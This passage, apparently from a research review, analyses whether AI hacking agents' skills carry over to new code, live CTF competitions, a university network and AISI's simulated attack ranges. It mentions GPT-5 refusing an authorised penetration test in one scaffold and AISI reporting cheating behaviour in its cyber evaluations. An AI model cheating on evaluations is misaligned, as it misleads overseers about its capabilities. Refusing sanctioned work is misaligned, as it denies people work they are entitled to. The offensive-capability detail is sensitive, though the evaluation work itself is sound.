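If the agents solved the easy families only 95% of the time, the result would be 13%, so the estimate doesn't depend much on the assumption. The same correction lowers the rate for the originals only slightly, from 98.0% to 97.5%, but it lowers the rate for combined insertions from 64% to 56%, and the rate for combined insertions with renaming from 56% to 45%. On challenges where the agent has to read the code, obfuscation removed nearly nine-tenths of the solves.

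A variant does the same thing as the original program, so its flag is the same. A model that could recall the flag from the challenge's description could submit it without reading the obfuscated code. Such recall can't have been common, since agents solved only 12% of these runs, typically by unpacking the code.

### Tools, budget or understanding

The solve rate on variants seems to depend more on how hard it is to find the lines that matter than on how unfamiliar the code looks. Renaming changes nearly every line but lowered the rate by less than a point, while combined insertion leaves the original lines as they were and lowered it by 34 points. If unfamiliarity were the problem, the rate should have fallen most when the program looked least like the original. Under the predictions set out at the start, a fall in the solve rate on variants is evidence for weak generalization, but the pattern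 of the falls doesn't fit that explanation well.

The agents' commands support this. On the originals, the models together issued 4,440 commands, or about four per run. They issued 4,535 on the renamed versions and 8,776 on the versions with combined insertions. Nearly all the growth came from Python scripts and tools for finding and printing parts of a file. Uses of grep, which searches a file for a word, rose from at most 26 to 1,786, and uses of sed, mostly to print chosen lines, rose from 124 to 943. Use of cat, which prints a whole file, stayed the same.

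One run by DeepSeek V3.2 illustrates what the searching was for. The challenge, Primary Knowledge, encrypts a message, written as a number m, with a formula from the RSA cipher:

c = m^e mod n

In real RSA, n is the product of two large primes, and decryption requires a second exponent, d, which is hard to find without knowing those primes. The designer of Primary Knowledge made n a single prime. The solver can then easily find d, the number for which e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n − 1, and recover the message as m = c^d mod n. For example, take n = 11, e = 3 and m = 4. The program computes 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 11, so c is 9. Since 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 10, d is 7. The solver then computes 9⁷, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11, and 4 is the message.

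In the renamed version with combined insertions, the program was too long for the agent to print at once. The agent searched it for words such as "encrypt", "flag" and "secret", and for Python's function for raising numbers to a power. It found the line that loads the flag and another that looked like RSA encryption. It then searched for functions that convert text to numbers, printed the eleven lines around the match, and solved the challenge much as it had solved the original. The searches worked partly because renaming doesn't affect functions from Python or its libraries.

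Agents had the tools to cope with inserted code and used them, but it's less clear why they sometimes failed. Honarvar and colleagues report that 97.9% of failed runs reached the token limit, while 1.1% submitted three wrong flags and 1% reached InterCode-CTF's message limit. They infer that the changes usually made the challenges need so much work that agents used up even a generous token limit, rather than leading them into logical errors.

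The 97.9% is not strong evidence that budget was the problem, because a run could fail in only these three ways. An agent that understood the program but needed more time would reach the token limit, and so would one that didn't understand it at all, unless it guessed. In the reverse engineering study discussed earlier, agents could give up, and GPT-5.3 Codex did so in 98% of its failures. The rarity of wrong flags suggests that the agents seldom misread a program confidently enough to submit a false answer, but it doesn't show that they were close to the right one.

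Program length by itself probably doesn't explain most of the fall in solve rate. Inserted code uses up tokens when the agent reads it, and a long file printed early in a run uses far more if the limit counts the conversation again each time the scaffold sends it to the model. But Honarvar and colleagues designed the combined version to be about as long as a version with only one kind of insertion, and its solve rate was 64.0%, against 88.5% to 97.0% for the versions with one kind. The agents also had to do more work per line, either because the structure was harder to understand or because the padding was harder to skip.

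Missing tools are a more plausible explanation for failures on obfuscated programs. The successful agents typically recognised that the code was compressed and wrote a short Python script to decompress it. In one of DeepSeek's failed attempts on Primary Knowledge, the agent also recognised the compression, but its script had a syntax error. It tried several other approaches without success, and by the time it wrote a correct script, it had too few tokens left to finish. A ready-made unpacking command would probably have saved that run, as would more tokens. The failure is hard to attribute to a lack of understanding, since the agent identified the problem almost immediately.

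Nishizaka and colleagues provide some evidence that time matters here. One of their compiled challenges, oño, hides its real code until the program is running, and only 6.5% of the human teams solved it. Claude Code running Opus 4.5, one of the models in the Evolve-CTF experiment, solved it, as did Codex and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro. They took between 32 and 46 minutes, and mostly let the program unpack itself and then copied the code out of memory. Opus 4.5 can evidently unpack a hidden program given enough time. The two experiments used different scaffolds and kinds of packing, though, so we can't say how many of the obfuscated Python challenges it would solve with the same freedom.

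Asking the models to think more didn't help consistently. Honarvar and colleagues scored each configuration by how often it beat another configuration on the same version of a challenge, with ties counting as half. High reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score from 46.4% to 52.4%, lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 60.4% to 56.1%, and hardly affected the other two models. Extra thinking also takes tokens, so it may have used up the token budget. Gemini 3 Pro at its ordinary setting ranked first, and did visibly better than the others on several obfuscated versions and on those with combined insertions. All the models had the same tools and token limit, so neither ruled out better results, though a better model may simply waste fewer tokens.

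Rerunning the failures with ten times the budget, and separately with an unpacking tool installed, would settle most of this. Honarvar and colleagues say that larger budgets would be interesting but expensive. Until someone does this, I read their results as suggesting that the agents' skill carries over well to code that looks different, and that limited budgets and poor comprehension both plausibly contribute to the failures on code that takes a lot of work to read.

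### Renamed and reworded reverse engineering challenges

A much milder alteration seems at first to have had a larger effect. Benkraouda and colleagues left the program unchanged but rewrote the text around it by hand, renaming each challenge in one test and paraphrasing its description in another. They then reran three models on challenges that each model had already solved. The table shows the percentage of those challenges that the model failed on the rerun.

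| Benchmark | Model | Lost after renaming | Lost after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| picoCTF | Opus 4.7 | 4% | 0% |
| picoCTF | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5% | 5% |
| picoCTF | GPT-5 | 5% | 5% |
| NYU CTF Bench | Opus 4.7 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| NYU CTF Bench | GPT-5.3 Codex | 18.8% | 12.5% |
| NYU CTF Bench | GPT-5 | 30.0% | 25.0% |

Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on surface cues to some extent, but also analyze the challenges, since they still solve most of the ones they solved before the changes. Both conclusions are plausible. A famous challenge's name might well trigger recall of a writeup, in which case renaming the challenge would remove that cue.

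However, it would be odd if changing a challenge's title reduced GPT-5's solves by 30%, when renaming everything inside a program lowered the scores of the models in the Evolve-CTF experiment by less than a point. It is also odd that the new names made the least difference on picoCTF, where memorization was easier to detect and Opus 4.7 could recite two flags from the descriptions. The picoCTF challenges may be so easy that agents can solve them without having memorized them, or the drop on NYU CTF Bench may have little to do with the names.

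The numbers of challenges are also small. The NYU CTF Bench percentages are consistent with renaming having made Opus 4.7 lose 2 of 26 challenges, GPT-5.3 Codex lose 3 of 16 and GPT-5 lose 6 of 20. With the same totals, the models would have lost 2, 2 and 5 challenges respectively after paraphrasing.

### The drop that comes from rerunning

Retesting an agent only on the challenges it solved will usually produce a drop, even if nothing changes, because some of the original solves were lucky. The agent might have had a 30% chance on a challenge and happened to succeed, in which case it will probably fail the retest. Challenges that it was unlucky to fail are left out, so no gains can offset the losses.

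How many solves an agent loses on a rerun depends on how consistent it is. An agent whose chance of solving each challenge is either 0% or 100% loses none, while an agent with a 50% chance on every challenge loses half of its solves on average.

The three runs per challenge by Bouchari and colleagues make it possible to estimate this for a real agent. Neither they nor Benkraouda and colleagues make the calculation, which goes as follows. Pick one of the agent's successful runs at random, then pick one of the other two runs on the same challenge, and ask how often that one succeeded as well. A challenge solved in k of the three runs offers k successful runs to start from, and for each of them, k − 1 of the other two runs also succeeded. The expected success rate on a rerun is therefore

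Σ k(k − 1) / Σ 2k

where both sums run over all the challenges. The simplest agent, with only an executor, solved 5 challenges once, 2 twice and 12 three times:

- Σ k(k − 1) = 5 × 0 + 2 × 2 + 12 × 6 = 76
- Σ 2k = 2 × (5 + 4 + 36) = 90
- 76 / 90 = 84%

The most structured agent, which also has a planner and an evaluator, solved 1 challenge once, 2 twice and 16 three times. The same calculation gives 100 / 106, or 94%, for this agent and 90% for the agent with an intermediate level of structure.

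So if we had rerun one run's solves unaltered, we would have expected to lose 6% to 16% of them, depending on the scaffold. The loss was similar when Dhakal and colleagues ran the full XBOW collection twice. Codex with GPT-5 failed to repeat 11 of its 70 solves, or 16%.

Benkraouda and colleagues don't report rerunning the unaltered challenges, and they list the lack of repeated runs among their study's limitations. Without a rerun, they can't attribute the whole drop to the new names and descriptions, although they say their design isolates the effect of those changes.

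If the range of 6% to 16% applies here, it is enough to explain Opus 4.7's loss of 7.7% on NYU CTF Bench and all or most of GPT-5.3 Codex's losses of 12.5% and 18.8%. GPT-5's losses are larger, but an agent with a 16% chance of losing each of 20 challenges would lose six or more about 8% of the time, so GPT-5's result is weak evidence that the name mattered. The range comes from web challenges and other scaffolds, and the true figure for GPT-5 on these programs could easily be higher or lower.

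The rerun effect also explains why the benchmarks differ. These models solved most of the picoCTF challenges, presumably with a high chance of success on each, so few of their solves depended on luck and were likely to fail on a rerun. On NYU CTF Bench, they solved between about a quarter and a half of the challenges, and more of those solves probably depended on luck.

The researchers' measure of partial progress doesn't settle the question. On the renamed NYU challenges, GPT-5.3 Codex still completed 75% of the reverse engineering stages but lost some of its flags, which looks more like bad luck near the end than like not knowing how to proceed. GPT-5's share fell from 70% to 59%. Benkraouda and colleagues describe the changes on picoCTF as near zero, but their own figures show GPT-5 falling there from 71% to 59%. It kept 95% of its solves, so this measure can evidently fall even when an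 agent still solves nearly everything it did before.

There are two simple remedies. The experimenter can rerun the originals alongside the variants and subtract the drop on the originals from the drop on the variants. If GPT-5 had repeated 84% of its solves on unaltered challenges and 70% on renamed ones, the new names would account for 14 points of the 30-point drop. Alternatively, the experimenter can run every variant, whether or not the agent solved the original, so that lucky gains offset lucky losses. The Evolve-CTF experiment avoided the problem this way, running every version, including the original, five times.

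### What stays the same in a variant

Even a well-run variant experiment tests only part of what people mean by generalization. The variants in a family are all designed to have the same solution method, which keeps the comparison fair. But an agent that has memorized the method from a writeup can use it on all 24 versions, as long as it still recognises the challenge. It can often do so from the prompt and the encrypted message, which Evolve-CTF doesn't change. High solve rates on variants are therefore good evidence that an agent doesn't depend on the exact text of the code, but they do little to show that it could have found the method without help.

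A harder test would change the problem slightly as well. Suppose that Dynastic shifted each letter by twice its position plus three:

c = (p + 2i + 3) mod 26

An agent that remembered only "subtract the position" would now get nonsense, while one that could read the code would have no more trouble than before. Honarvar and colleagues mention their programming benchmark Turbulence, which applies this principle by grouping problems that are about equally hard but need different solutions. Nobody seems to have built the equivalent for hacking challenges. Each version would need a new solution, whereas Evolve-CTF can reuse the old one, and the experimenter would have to show that the versions were equally difficult. Even this would test only a familiar technique, so an agent could pass and still fail on a kind of attack it had never seen.

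The choice of challenges also matters. The agents solved 98% of the originals, mostly high-school tasks, using only a fraction of their budget. On a challenge that already takes most of the budget, the same insertions might hurt performance far more. This is hard to test with variants, because an agent that usually fails the original can't do much worse on a variant. Few Cybench challenges were suitable for Honarvar and colleagues, because the models they used for selection could reliably solve only two of 18. Newer models solve many more, so the same experiment with harder challenges should now be possible.

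All 16 families are in Python, which models read and write particularly well. Honarvar and colleagues suggest extending the method to C++, Rust and challenges that mix languages. There seem to be no comparable studies of web applications or binary exploitation, although variants would be possible there too. For example, one could rename a website's pages and form fields without touching the flaw, or compile a vulnerable program with different settings, as long as the known exploit still worked.

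Nishizaka and colleagues collected 24 compiled programs, which provide the nearest evidence from another kind of challenge. Competition designers had protected many of them in ways that resemble Evolve-CTF's changes. There are no unprotected versions for comparison, and a heavily protected challenge may be hard for other reasons. Still, the agents' failures suggest what a stronger transformation might look like. One challenge, GATTA, checks its input with a cipher that has the structure of XTEA, a published cipher, but contains constants that suggest other well-known ciphers. In several runs, the agent misidentified the cipher and kept working on that basis. Only ChatGPT-5.2 Pro solved the challenge, after 135 minutes. In another challenge, Jormugandr, a decompiler's output made it look as if the program called a function that it never runs, and several agents derived a false answer from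 that function.

Evolve-CTF has no false clues like these. A loop that never runs wastes an agent's time but doesn't point to a wrong answer, whereas the constants in GATTA mislead solvers who know which ciphers usually use them. Adding such clues to a challenge the agent can already solve would directly test whether it analyses the program or relies on familiar patterns. Human solvers would need to attempt the same variants, because the clues were designed to fool people too, and a variant that stops competent humans doesn't test brittleness.

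## Testing on new challenges and unfamiliar networks

An agent that solves every variant of Dynastic may still be following a method that the model learned from a writeup. Unpublished challenges are the most direct test of generalization, because they have no public writeup that could have been in the model's training data or that the agent could find during the test. However, competition designers often rework old tricks, so a familiar technique can still solve a new challenge.

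The bigger problem is that new challenges may simply be harder. Suppose an agent solves 30% of easy challenges and 2% of hard ones, and it makes no difference whether they are old or new. On an old benchmark where 45% of the challenges are easy, it solves

0.45 × 30% + 0.55 × 2% = 14.6%

In a new competition where only 15% are easy, it solves

0.15 × 30% + 0.85 × 2% = 6.2%

The solve rate has more than halved, although this agent generalizes perfectly.

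### Five live competitions in 2025

These invented numbers are close to the real ones Lee and colleagues found with CTFusion, their system for entering agents in live CTFs, competitions that are still running. Giving several agents separate accounts would fill the scoreboard with extra teams, while on a shared account, each agent would see challenges the others had solved as already closed. CTFusion avoids both problems by placing a program between the agents and the competition's server. The program forwards the first correct flag for each challenge and checks later submissions itself, so the organisers see one ordinary team and each agent sees only its own progress.

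The team entered five competitions in July and August 2025. They ran the same three models as in their web-search experiment in both EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, again with a limit of three attempts at about $3 each. For comparison, they used the same 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench.

| Model | Scaffold | Solved in live competitions | Solved on NYU CTF Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 9.7% | 19.4% |
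| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 14.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 5.1% | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 6.8% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| All combinations | | 6.3% | 14.4% |

EnIGMA's average fell from 16.3% to 7.2% and D-CIPHER's from 12.6% to 5.3%, so the two scaffolds lost almost the same proportion of their solves (56% and 58%). Lee and colleagues also give 16.8% for EnIGMA in one place, but the individual results average 16.3%.

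If agents failed on new challenges because they lacked interactive tools, EnIGMA's performance should have dropped noticeably less than D-CIPHER's. EnIGMA's tools did seem to help with the problem they were built for. In the NYU CTF Bench logs, 21% of its failed attempts ended because a program hung or never gave back control, compared with 39% of D-CIPHER's. Yet the tools didn't reduce the drop, so the cause is probably something both scaffolds faced, either the models' limits or the challenges themselves.

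The results don't fit the strong form of the generalization explanation very well either. On that view, a better scaffold should help only with familiar challenges, but EnIGMA kept its lead over D-CIPHER, with 29% more solves per challenge on the old benchmark and 36% more in the live competitions. The live lead is fragile, though. The percentages fit a total of 176 live challenges, which implies 38 solves for EnIGMA and 28 for D-CIPHER across all three models, and eight of the ten extra solves came with GPT-4.1.

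To compare difficulty, Lee and colleagues used the weights that CTFtime assigns to competitions, which depend on who takes part, how teams place and how the community votes. The average weight was 39.6 for the five live events and 31.6 for the events behind NYU CTF Bench. They call these averages broadly comparable, but the live events were harder on this measure, so difficulty probably explains part of the gap. The weights also apply to whole events, not individual challenges. Three of the live events had weights just under 25, below the NYU CTF Bench average, and comparing those three separately would have been fairer. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate difficulty from contamination.

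Human solve rates for each challenge would allow a better adjustment for difficulty. The experimenter could compare the agent's solve rates on old and new challenges that about a tenth of the teams solved, then repeat this for easier and harder groups. A gap between old and new challenges within each group would be hard to attribute to difficulty.

The rankings suggest that some of the low scores reflect hard competitions rather than brittleness. At UIUCTF, the event with the highest weight, 343 of the 985 teams solved nothing. GPT-4.1 with EnIGMA would have placed 335th and Gemini 2.5 Flash 462nd with either scaffold, all above the median team. At SekaiCTF, five of the six combinations of model and scaffold earned no place, but more than half of the 2,239 teams didn't solve anything either. Many registered teams barely try, so beating the median is a modest achievement.

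### Competitions in 2026

Newer models had replaced all three by the time the CTFusion paper appeared in 2026, and results in some competitions had changed greatly. The security consultancy Include Security sent people to BSidesSF, a long-running competition in San Francisco with easy to medium challenges. In 2025, only the winning team came close to solving everything. In 2026, according to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), 16 teams solved every challenge, and each challenge was solved by at least 25 teams.

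The author, who had placed fifth alone in 2025, entered with Claude Code running Opus 4.6. The agent had a virtual machine full of hacking tools, including a browser and a decompiler, and a one-sentence prompt telling it to solve the challenge and track its progress. With occasional guidance from the author, it solved almost every challenge. The top ten teams had automated the whole process, and agents solved most challenges minutes after release. The author reported that Claude Code and Codex could solve everything, including binary-exploitation challenges that would probably have gone unsolved a year earlier, except a few challenges that involved searching public information.

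This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the generalization explanation, since no writeups of the challenges existed yet. But it is a participant's report, not a controlled test. People chose what to work on and sometimes steered the agents, and the successful teams spent freely on parallel attempts. The winning team ran several models at once and used another model to pass useful findings between them. Models and tools had both improved since CTFusion's runs, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The participant also suspects that the easier challenges tend to be small variations on published ones, in which case their solutions would be familiar even though the programs were new.

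Include Security, by contrast, reports that agents couldn't solve most challenges alone at two of the hardest competitions, hxp in December 2025 and DEF CON in August 2025, though this evidence is older. Members of Organizers, a top team, said that the best competitions still had challenges that were hard for language models. Features that seem to make challenges harder for models include poorly documented software, documentation that contradicts the source code, and types of cryptanalysis with few existing writeups.

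We would expect that list if agents rely on material from the models' training. But challenges with little documentation are harder for people too, and the players gave impressions rather than solve rates. In Fujiwara and colleagues' binary-exploitation tests, Codex solved 23 of 28 new challenges in two hours each, which also suggests that agents can do a good deal of difficult work without published solutions.

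The spread of agents has also made solve rates a less reliable measure of difficulty. Rates from recent competitions combine the work of players and the agents they run, and almost half the players in the room at BSidesSF already had ChatGPT open in 2025. Human solve rates can still measure the difficulty of old challenges, but measuring new ones requires timing experts who work without AI help.

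### A university network

Even in an unpublished CTF challenge, the agent is told that there is a flag and roughly where to look. A real network contains thousands of machines, most of them irrelevant, and there is no signal when the agent has found everything. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets (separate sections of a network). The university agreed to the test, and staff watched the agents throughout.

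Ten professionals each spent up to ten hours looking for vulnerabilities. The team also ran six existing agents and two configurations of their own scaffold, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervisor keeps notes and a task list, writes instructions for sub-agents and launches several at once. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. ARTEMIS can also summarise its progress, clear its memory and resume, so it can run far longer than the other agents. It ran for 16 hours, but the team counted only the first ten.

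For each valid finding, the score was

technical complexity + severity weight

The severity weight ranged from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. Technical complexity combined how hard the vulnerability was to detect and to exploit, and only participants who exploited it received full credit.

| Scaffold | Model | Submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Five models as supervisors, Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
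| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, the scaffold from Cybench | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |
| MAPTA, a hacking scaffold | GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Incalmo, a scaffold for network attacks | GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The human scores ranged from 25.4 to 111.4. The better ARTEMIS configuration came second overall, behind one professional.

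Five of the rows use GPT-5, yet their scores range from 0 to 53.2. MAPTA scored 0 because GPT-5 refused the task, though it did not refuse inside ARTEMIS. Incalmo stalled while exploring the network because its fixed plan of tasks didn't suit what it found. The same model did useful work in other scaffolds, so the scaffolds caused both failures, though MAPTA's had nothing to do with hacking skill.

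GPT-5 solved 48.6% of Cybench in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference of about one task out of 37. On the university network, switching from CyAgent to ARTEMIS nearly tripled the score. The better scaffold therefore helped much more in the new environment than on familiar challenges, the opposite of what we would expect if the strong form of the generalization explanation were true. Lin and colleagues think ARTEMIS adds no security knowledge but improves planning and execution in large environments, which seems right.

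The size of the benefit is uncertain because each configuration had only one run and the scoring rewards technical depth more than ordinary penetration testing does. Counting valid findings alone, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 led Codex and CyAgent with the same model by only 6 to 4. Time may also explain much of the lead. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours, so ARTEMIS had many more chances to find something. A fairer comparison would restart Codex repeatedly for ten hours and remove duplicate findings.

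Lin and colleagues attribute the gap between the two ARTEMIS configurations to the models. But the better configuration also cost $944 to run, compared with $291 for the other, and used a rotating mixture of supervisors, so it isn't clear which of these differences mattered.

### Browsers, hints and missed vulnerabilities

ARTEMIS could not operate a browser's graphical interface, one of the clearest cases of a missing tool in this research. Eight of the ten professionals found a critical vulnerability in a remote-control system with such an interface. ARTEMIS struggled with the system, reported some minor misconfigurations and moved on. It also reported failed logins as successful because it misread a server response that a person looking at the page would have understood.

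The same limitation helped ARTEMIS elsewhere. Six professionals found a vulnerability in a server-management page. An older server had the same flaw, but modern browsers wouldn't load its page, and the humans gave up. ARTEMIS reached the page from the command line and found the flaw on both servers. The humans failed, much as many agents do, because the environment didn't support their usual way of working.

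The team also tested whether ARTEMIS could find four vulnerabilities that it had missed but humans had found. They gave the GPT-5 configuration five levels of help, from a detailed hint down to just the name of the machine, with up to two hours at each level. It succeeded in 8 of the 20 trials and found each vulnerability at least once. It found three of the four with the most detailed hints and one with only the machine's name.

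Lin and colleagues conclude that ARTEMIS has more trouble recognizing vulnerabilities than exploiting them, which is consistent with the Second Look study. The trials where it received only the machine's name serve as a rough control, but the difference between one success in four and three in four is small. More help also didn't always lead to success. ARTEMIS found the remote-control vulnerability with only the machine's name but missed it with the most detailed hint, so chance played a part. In the unsuccessful trials, it often found something less serious and moved on, which a supervisor could discourage without any improvement in the model.

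### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

A live network is realistic, but experimenters can't reset it to test an agent repeatedly, as they can with a cyber range. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it.

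Even a reliable agent can often fail to complete a long attack. If an agent had the same chance q of completing each step and couldn't recover from a failure, its chance of completing all 32 steps would be q³². With q = 90%, it would finish only 3% of runs. It would need a q of about 96% to finish 30% of runs and about 98% to finish 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty and agents can retry, but the calculation shows why a low completion rate isn't strong evidence that an agent's skills fail to carry over to new networks.

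In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It finished 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The three complete runs account for 96 of roughly 220 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6's average. Mythos Preview may therefore have improved on Opus 4.6 mainly by getting past a few obstacles in some of its runs.

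| Model | Reported | Complete runs, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the May results. A rise from three completed runs to six could well be luck, since two equally good versions that each finish 45% of their runs on average would differ by three or more runs about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had previously completed this range, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI noted that the earlier version got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was not evidence that it couldn't handle industrial equipment.

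The count for GPT-5.5 also rose. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported 2 of 10 when AISI first announced the result, and AISI's later post reports 3.

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had nearly completed the attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. That month, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. It completed a simulated network attack in one run out of ten, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

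AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that a stall like this doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan. A simple way to find out would be to start the agent fresh at step 12 with everything it needed from the earlier steps. If it then succeeded, its problem was the length of the attack.

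AISI also has only a small set of ranges, so a model could do well because one of them happens to suit it. *RangeFactory* (2026) addresses this by using agents to assemble existing single-vulnerability environments into complete networks. Its benchmark has 1,148 ranges built from 287 attack chains. The agents tested on it were much better at breaking into the first machines than at continuing through the network. A tester could also use this design to separate the two possible causes of a stall, by checking that an agent can exploit each vulnerability by itself and then measuring how often it fails when the same vulnerabilities form a chain.

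In the summary of a July 2026 post, AISI reports cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A completed range therefore doesn't by itself prove that the agent carried out the intended attack, and the completion counts need the same checks as flags in a CTF.

### Token budgets

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and the models kept advancing as they used more tokens. AISI's paper on the two ranges, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computing used, with no plateau.

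The pattern was similar on smaller, CTF-like tasks, which AISI tested together with the AI security company Irregular. As AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the solve rate:

solve rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

AISI suggests that a model with a 5% solve rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. The budget is 25 times larger, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add a little over 5 points on average. The first doubling takes 2 million more tokens, but doubling again from 50 million would take another 50 million.

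Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Extra tokens helped older models much less, because they soon lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. Models from November 2025 onwards made better use of long runs, and AISI has since found that the latest models score even higher with budgets above 100 million tokens.

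This tests the effect of budget limits much more strongly than the reverse engineering study did, where raising the cap from $3 to $5 turned 10% to 15% of failures into successes. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive just under $60. A failure at $3 is therefore weak evidence that a recent model lacks the skill. The cap probably matters less for the CTFusion results, because those came from the older kind of model that gained little from longer runs.

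As set out at the start, both explanations predict that a larger budget would change little on new challenges. These steady gains therefore don't fit the strong form of either. AISI's tasks are private, so the agents can't have found published solutions to them.

The scaffold still contributes to these gains. AISI's agents had a tool that compressed their history so that long runs would fit in the context window. Without it, a budget of 50 million tokens might have been useless. AISI can't say how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model, but the model must account for some of the gain, since newer models gained more with the same type of scaffold.

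### Networks with defenders

AISI's ranges are small and deliberately vulnerable, with no active defenders and little of the defensive software that companies use. The agent starts with access to the network and isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore doesn't claim that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

The lack of alarms could matter a great deal for the token budget results. An agent that tries a hundred things until one works does well on an undefended range, but on a defended network each failed attempt gives someone a chance to notice and shut it out, so more tokens might help little. The university network in the ARTEMIS test had real defences, but its IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked, so the test doesn't show how the agent would do against a normal response.

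Some early tests include defences. In PACEbench, a 2025 benchmark listed by He et al., every agent scored zero on tasks protected by a web application firewall, software that filters suspicious requests to a website. Those agents predate the models that completed AISI's ranges. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) adds a second agent that defends the network while the first attacks it. The attacker receives only an address for the entry point and has to discover the rest of the network itself. AISI is also building ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

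Tests with a defender will also need human results for comparison, because the defences make the attack harder for people too.

### New tests and familiar benchmarks

Whether agents still do worse in new environments than on familiar benchmarks depends heavily on which models we compare. The Cybench scores that Lin and colleagues collected are from 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 55%. Comparing those scores with a range completed in 2026 doesn't show that agents now do better in new environments than on old challenges. Milner and colleagues' newer models, which included Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, recovered the flag in 74% of attempts across four public benchmarks, including Cybench.

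Following one model across several tests is safer. In tests by Dhakal and colleagues, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 92% of its attempts at XBOW's public challenges. It averaged 71.4% on the private tasks that AISI rates as expert level, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It completed The Last Ones in three runs out of ten. The results get worse as the tests become less familiar, but the tests also become harder and longer, so we can't tell how much of the decline comes from unfamiliarity.

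AISI's longest private tasks suggest that unfamiliarity alone is no longer a severe obstacle for the best models. Six of them would take a human expert at least eight hours. With a budget of only 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Six tasks are a small sample, and private tasks may resemble published ones, but these results are far from the halving that Lee and colleagues saw with the models of early 2025. For the strongest models of 2026, any remaining lag on new challenges is most likely to appear in the hardest competitions and in long attacks, where researchers have not yet measured it with difficulty held constant.

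## Training on some challenges and testing on others

A training experiment changes the model and keeps the scaffold fixed. Researchers test an agent on one set of challenges, train its model on a different set, and then repeat the test. If the agent now solves challenges it used to fail, with the same tools, a missing tool can't have been the only reason it failed. The model also hadn't reached a fixed limit, since training improved it.

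Such a gain is weaker evidence about generalization. The model may have learned a way of working that carries over to new challenges, or the practice set may have contained challenges very similar to the test challenges. The model may also have learned only how to use the scaffold, such as how to format its commands.

### Practice on real challenges

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* reports an experiment of this kind. The team started with 658 challenges from 50 competitions held between 2011 and 2025. The challenges came from an archive run by pwn.college, a teaching project at Arizona State University. Setting up one old challenge can take an expert an hour, so the team had a language model write the set-up files. They built every challenge three times, and 650 of the 658 started and responded correctly each time.

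Two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3, then attempted the challenges in a faster version of the EnIGMA scaffold. They had 12 attempts per challenge between them and produced 1,006 successful runs. The team kept at most two runs per challenge so that easy challenges wouldn't dominate, which left 486 runs on 274 challenges. The team then trained three sizes of a third model, Qwen3, to imitate those runs.

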